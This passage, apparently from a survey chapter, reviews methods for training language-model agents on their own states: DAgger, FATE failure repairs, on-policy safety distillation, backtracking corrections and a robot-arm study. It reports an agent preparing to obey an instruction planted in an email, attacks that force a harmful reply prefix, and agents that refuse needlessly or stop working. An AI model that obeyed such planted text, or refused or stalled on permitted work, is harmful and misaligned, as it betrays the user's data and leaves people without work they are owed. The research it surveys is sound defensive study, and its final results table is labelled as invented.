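Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to collect labels where the learner needs them:

1. The expert performs the task several times, and the trainer records each state with the expert's action.
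2. The trainer fits a first policy to these records.
3. This policy performs the task itself. At every state it reaches, the expert names the action it would take there, but the policy's own action decides what happens next.
4. The trainer adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. The trainer repeats steps 3 and 4 many times, then keeps the policy that does best in validation.

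In the folder task, the agent would move the whole folder into the archive and the expert would label the resulting state, perhaps with "compare the dates on these pairs". Early policies can waste labels on states that a better policy would never reach. The expert can reduce this waste by taking over a random share of the steps in early rounds, but Ross and colleagues report that letting the learner take every step after the first round often works best.

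The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning, in which a learner commits to a policy before it sees the data that will test it. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy that acts in round $i$, and let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error rate of any policy $\pi$ on the states that $\pi_i$ visits. Under certain conditions, fitting each new policy to all the earlier data ensures that

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \le \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N$$

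The left side is the average error rate of the $N$ policies on their own states. The first term on the right, $\epsilon_N$, is the lowest error rate that any single policy could have achieved on all those states combined. The remaining term, $\gamma_N$, shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$.

At least one of the policies must do as well as the average, so its error rate on its own states is at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$. Putting this into the earlier bound, $uT\epsilon$, gives an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon_N + uT\gamma_N$. Once the number of rounds is of order $uT$, the second part no longer grows with the length of the run:

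$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

For a 50-step task in which one wrong action adds at most 5 to the cost, that means about 250 rounds, ignoring constants. The proof also assumes unlimited runs in each round and a loss that curves upward everywhere, which large neural networks don't have. The theorem is therefore a good reason to try the method on a language-model agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work.

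### An expert who can label bad states

With DAgger, an agent can only learn what the expert would do. If the expert has never seen a jumbled archive and labels the thirty files marked "(1)" as duplicates to delete, the agent will learn to delete them, and its error rate will be very low because it agrees with the expert. The theorem still holds, but $u$ is large, since one wrong move leads to thirty harmful deletions even if the expert takes over immediately.

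In some states, no action the expert recommends can restore safety. Once the agent has emailed a confidential file to a customer, for example, the expert can only recommend stopping and telling someone. Collecting labels also means letting an unsafe agent act, so developers need a sandbox that simulates the consequences of its actions.

The term $\epsilon_N$ sets another limit. If the expert knows which files people use and the agent can't find out, no policy available to the agent can match the expert's labels, and more rounds won't help.

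DAgger corrects one related mistake, an agent treating its own guess as evidence. An informed expert will label the next file without regard to the agent's earlier guesses, so the agent can learn to ignore them. If labels at the agent's own states help, that would therefore be evidence that its histories matter, but it wouldn't show whether a mess had confused the agent or its own actions had misled it.

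### Repairs of the agent's own failures

Yin and colleagues built a training loop called FATE around an agent's failed runs. The agent first attempts a set of training tasks. Automatic checks score each run on whether the agent stayed secure, did the task, avoided needless refusals and made valid tool calls. If a run fails any check, the same model receives the task, the failed run and the feedback, and writes eight corrected runs. For tasks with a working environment, the software resets the environment, carries out each corrected run from the start and scores it.

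The software discards repairs that score too low on usefulness, avoiding needless refusal or valid tool use. It also discards any repair if another scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The model then trains on the best of the remaining repairs, first by SFT and then by reinforcement learning that favors repairs scoring above their group's average. The main experiments repeat the whole loop twice.

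In one example, a user asks the agent to find a flight's arrival time in an email and add it to a travel note. The email also contains a planted instruction to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to do so. In the repaired run, the agent takes only the arrival time from the email, updates the note and sends nothing.

Yin and colleagues compared several versions of the training on Qwen3-8B-Instruct. The first two columns below come from AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions, and the last from harmful requests in AgentHarm.

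| Training | Attack succeeded | Task completed under attack | Complied with harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| More training, without repairs | 78.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| SFT on the failed runs themselves | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| Agent's own repairs, unchecked | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Agent's own repairs, chosen for security alone | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
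| Repairs by a stronger outside model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

Repairs clearly help, and not because the agent does less. Under FATE, success on harmless tasks rose from 74.2% to 83.6%, and needless refusals fell slightly. Still, more than half the attacks succeeded after training, so safety was far from restored.

FATE did slightly better than a version that used repairs from an outside model. Yin and colleagues describe the outside model only as a different source of repairs, which implies that both versions correct the agent's own failures. If so, FATE's lead reflects who wrote the corrections and isn't evidence for training on the agent's own states. Outside repairs achieved about 90% of FATE's reduction in successful attacks and 92% of its reduction in harmful compliance, so a developer with a good outside teacher loses little by using it.

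FATE also differs from DAgger in that each repair is a complete new run from the initial state, so it shows the agent how to avoid the mistake, not how to continue after making it. The training prompt includes the failed run as something to rewrite, but the reset has already removed that run's effects. For the folder task, a repair would move the finished reports one at a time, so the archive would never become jumbled.

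The improvement may therefore have little to do with drift. In the email example, the agent could have obeyed the planted instruction without making a mistake first. FATE finds tasks on which the agent fails and supplies good runs for them, which should also help an agent that fails because the tasks are unfamiliar or because it never learned the relevant lesson. A useful control would be to train the agent on the same number of checked runs on randomly chosen tasks.

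### Chat models trained on their own replies

Two studies of chat models come closer to varying the states. Both use distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. In the on-policy version, the student writes a reply and the teacher gives its probabilities at every point in that reply. The student's partial reply corresponds to the agent's history.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used a small teacher model whose developers had built safety into its original training text. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, learned from the teacher's probabilities on replies written by either the student or the teacher. They then trained the student on school mathematics, because harmless training like this often weakens a model's safety.

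| Safety training of the student | Harmful replies at first | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Safety-built teacher, teacher's text | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Safety-built teacher, student's text | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Ordinary safety-trained teacher, student's text | 1.78% | 15.82% |

At first, the student was almost perfectly safe regardless of whose text it had learned from. The gap appeared only after the mathematics training. So the result concerns how well safety survives later training, which is a different problem from staying safe over a long run. The last row also shows that learning on the student's own text wasn't enough without the right teacher.

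Even the later gap may not come from the text alone, because Shang and colleagues changed the loss as well. If $p(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the teacher's, the two losses at each point are

$$\text{student's text: } \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad \text{teacher's text: } \sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Suppose the student gives a harmful word a probability of 10%, the teacher gives it 0.1%, and both give the remaining probability to a single safe word. The loss used for the student's own text is then 0.37, while the other loss is 0.10. The first penalizes this kind of error almost four times as heavily, which might explain some of its advantage regardless of which text it is applied to.

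Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, used a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. They gave the copy an extra instruction to behave safely and used it to guide the ordinary model, which wrote its replies without the instruction. They compared this with SFT on safe replies that the same model had written under a refusal instruction. The prompts for both methods came from the same source.

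The on-policy method scored higher on all five models, by an average of 4 points on a 100-point scale that penalizes both harmful replies and needless refusals. The gain ranged from 8.85 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.30 on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, harmful replies rose from 1.1% to 1.9%, and the overall score improved only because the model refused fewer harmless requests.

A more telling test forced each model to begin its reply with harmful text, a state that good demonstrations wouldn't contain. The on-policy method did better on every model, as expected if training on a model's own text helps it recover from a bad start. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, these attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% after SFT. However, the on-policy method did worse on three of the five models against attacks that repeatedly rewrote the prompt in response to the model's replies.

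This comparison also changed more than the training text. SFT trains the model on one chosen token at each position, while the on-policy method uses the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens. The safety instruction may also have differed, because Fu and colleagues chose their on-policy teacher's instruction from 30 candidates. Stronger instructions produced safer students. Neither study involved tools, so no reply changed anything outside the conversation.

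### Corrections joined to a flawed beginning

Ordinary SFT can also cover the learner's own states if the training examples contain its mistakes. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) constructs such examples for mathematical reasoning. A student model works on a problem step by step while a teacher model assigns a probability to each step. If the probability falls below a threshold, the software stops the student. The threshold is lower where the teacher is uncertain, since several next steps may then be reasonable.

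The mistake may have begun before the error became visible, so the software searches back for the step where the teacher's probability dropped most sharply. The teacher then writes a correct solution starting just before that step. The training example consists of the student's whole flawed beginning, a word such as "However", and the teacher's correction, which trains the student to correct its own mistakes.

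With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student succeeded on 34.2% of its attempts at problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. SFT on the teacher's own solutions gave 21.3%, and training on the corrected solution alone gave 32.1%. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, the difference between 34.2% and 32.1% is five attempts out of 240. Scores on two other mathematics tests also fell by about two points when the flawed part was left out. Including the flawed part probably helps, but most of the improvement over SFT remained without it.

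Wang, Yan and colleagues also raise an objection to DAgger-style training with a language model as the expert, because a teacher reading the student's flawed work is in an unfamiliar state too and may give worse advice. They found that as solutions grew longer, the teacher's predictions after the student's text differed more from its predictions after its own text. The teacher also gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. A good teacher should give a wrong step a low probability, so this alone doesn't show that the advice was bad. But removing the step of looking back for the source of the error lowered the AIME score to 30.8%, which fits their concern.

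Developers can't use this method unchanged for agents. In mathematics, a solution that starts from the point before the error still works, because the error changed only the text. In the folder task, a correction that starts from the point before the bad move would begin "move the first finished report to the archive", although every report is already there. The teacher has to see the jumbled archive and write the correction from that state. The trainer should also leave the flawed actions out of the loss, as Slinko and colleagues did.

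The best evidence that such examples help agents is still the desktop recovery experiment, which tested skill rather than safety.

### Robots that lost their skill

In *PACT*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison close to the one needed here, though with simulated robot arms. Their teacher combines the robot's original policy with a correction that steers the robot away from unsafe contact. The teacher calculates this correction from the exact positions of the objects, while the student has only a camera image and learns to reproduce the teacher's movements.

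The researchers applied this teacher to runs from different sources. The table shows their results averaged over four tasks, including pouring water and stacking blocks.

| Runs that supplied the states | Safe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| Expert demonstrations | 40.0% | 68.3% |
| The original policy's runs | 43.3% | 72.3% |
| The teacher's runs | 45.5% | 72.8% |
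| The current policy's runs, renewed each round | 70.8% | 85.8% |

The experiment can't show how much training on the policy's own states added, because the version in the last row was also the only one that tightened the safety limits gradually from round to round. That tightening was essential: when Wu and colleagues kept the renewed runs but imposed the full limits at once, the robot's performance dropped sharply.

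The other rows use the same teacher and loss and differ only in where the runs come from. Training on the original policy's states instead of the expert's raised safety by only three points, and training on the teacher's states raised it slightly more. This may be partly because the policy changes as it learns, so the original policy's states soon no longer match the states it reaches. DAgger collects new data every round for the same reason.

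Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that plain cloning of the teacher's own runs was safer than a method related to DAgger. In that method, the original policy begins a run, the teacher takes over, and the robot learns from the successful results. It produced safe runs 49.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for plain cloning, which was safer on all four tasks. The method keeps only successes and doesn't label every state, so this isn't a fair trial of DAgger, but it shows that clean demonstrations from a safe teacher can lead to safer behavior than corrections of the learner's runs.

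Three other on-policy methods ended with the robot completing almost no tasks. One of them repeatedly trained the robot on only its own safe, successful runs, much as a curator would select demonstrations. Wu and colleagues attribute such collapses to a kind of drift during training. A partly trained policy strays into unfamiliar states, its next training data come from those states, and a teacher that addresses only safety doesn't show it how to get back to the task. The resulting robot may cause little harm simply because it does so little.

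Language-model agents could fail in the same way. If the label for every messy state is "stop and ask", the agent may learn to stop whenever a folder looks untidy. The labels should include safe ways to finish the work, and the trainer should track how many tasks the agent completes after every round.

### The missing experiment

Each of these comparisons changes something besides the states, or measures something other than an agent's safety over a run. A cleaner experiment would start with one agent, fine-tuned on curated demonstrations, that is safe on fixed histories but less safe in rollouts. Researchers would train several copies of it with the same number of new labels on the same tasks, varying only whose states the labels cover.

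One copy of the agent would train on labeled states from new demonstrations, and another on labeled states that the agent reached after leaving the demonstrated path. The two sets should come from similar points in the run, because late steps may be riskier. They should also contain the same number of decisions where the agent could do harm. Otherwise the second copy might improve only because it trained on more of these decisions.

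Training another copy with labels at states from the agent's own runs before any departure would help to separate these explanations. If this copy improved as much as the one with labels from after the departures, the departures wouldn't explain the improvement.

The same teacher should label every state, with full access to the environment and without knowing which copy the label is for. People should check a sample of labels from each set. If 2% of labels are unsafe at clean states but 15% are unsafe at messy states, the teacher's errors could explain a disappointing result. All copies should train with the same loss, on the labeled actions only, for the same number of updates.

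The researchers would then score each copy on held-out tasks in both ways. The results below are invented. They are the number of unsafe choices per 20-step run, and they start from the agent in the earlier example of excess error.

| New labels | Unsafe choices, demonstrated histories | Unsafe choices, own histories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Demonstrated states | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
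| Own states before a departure | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Own states after a departure | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Results like these would be strong evidence for drift, because labels from after the departures barely change the fixed-history score but remove most of the extra harm in rollouts, while the other labels improve both scores by similar amounts. If all three kinds of label had improved both scores about equally, a general lack of practice at dangerous decisions would be the more likely explanation.

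Drift could still be the cause even if labels at the agent's own states failed to help. There might be too few labels, or the agent might be unable to learn from them. To check, the researchers could score the retrained copy on new messy states from the original agent's runs. If the copy acts safely there but still does harm in its own rollouts, it may be reaching different bad states, and the next step would be a second round of labels.

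To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of harmful runs from 20% to 10%, the researchers would need about 200 independent runs of each copy, preferably on 200 different tasks. They should also repeat the training several times, because copies trained in the same way can differ noticeably, as they did in the robot-arm study by Fan and colleagues.
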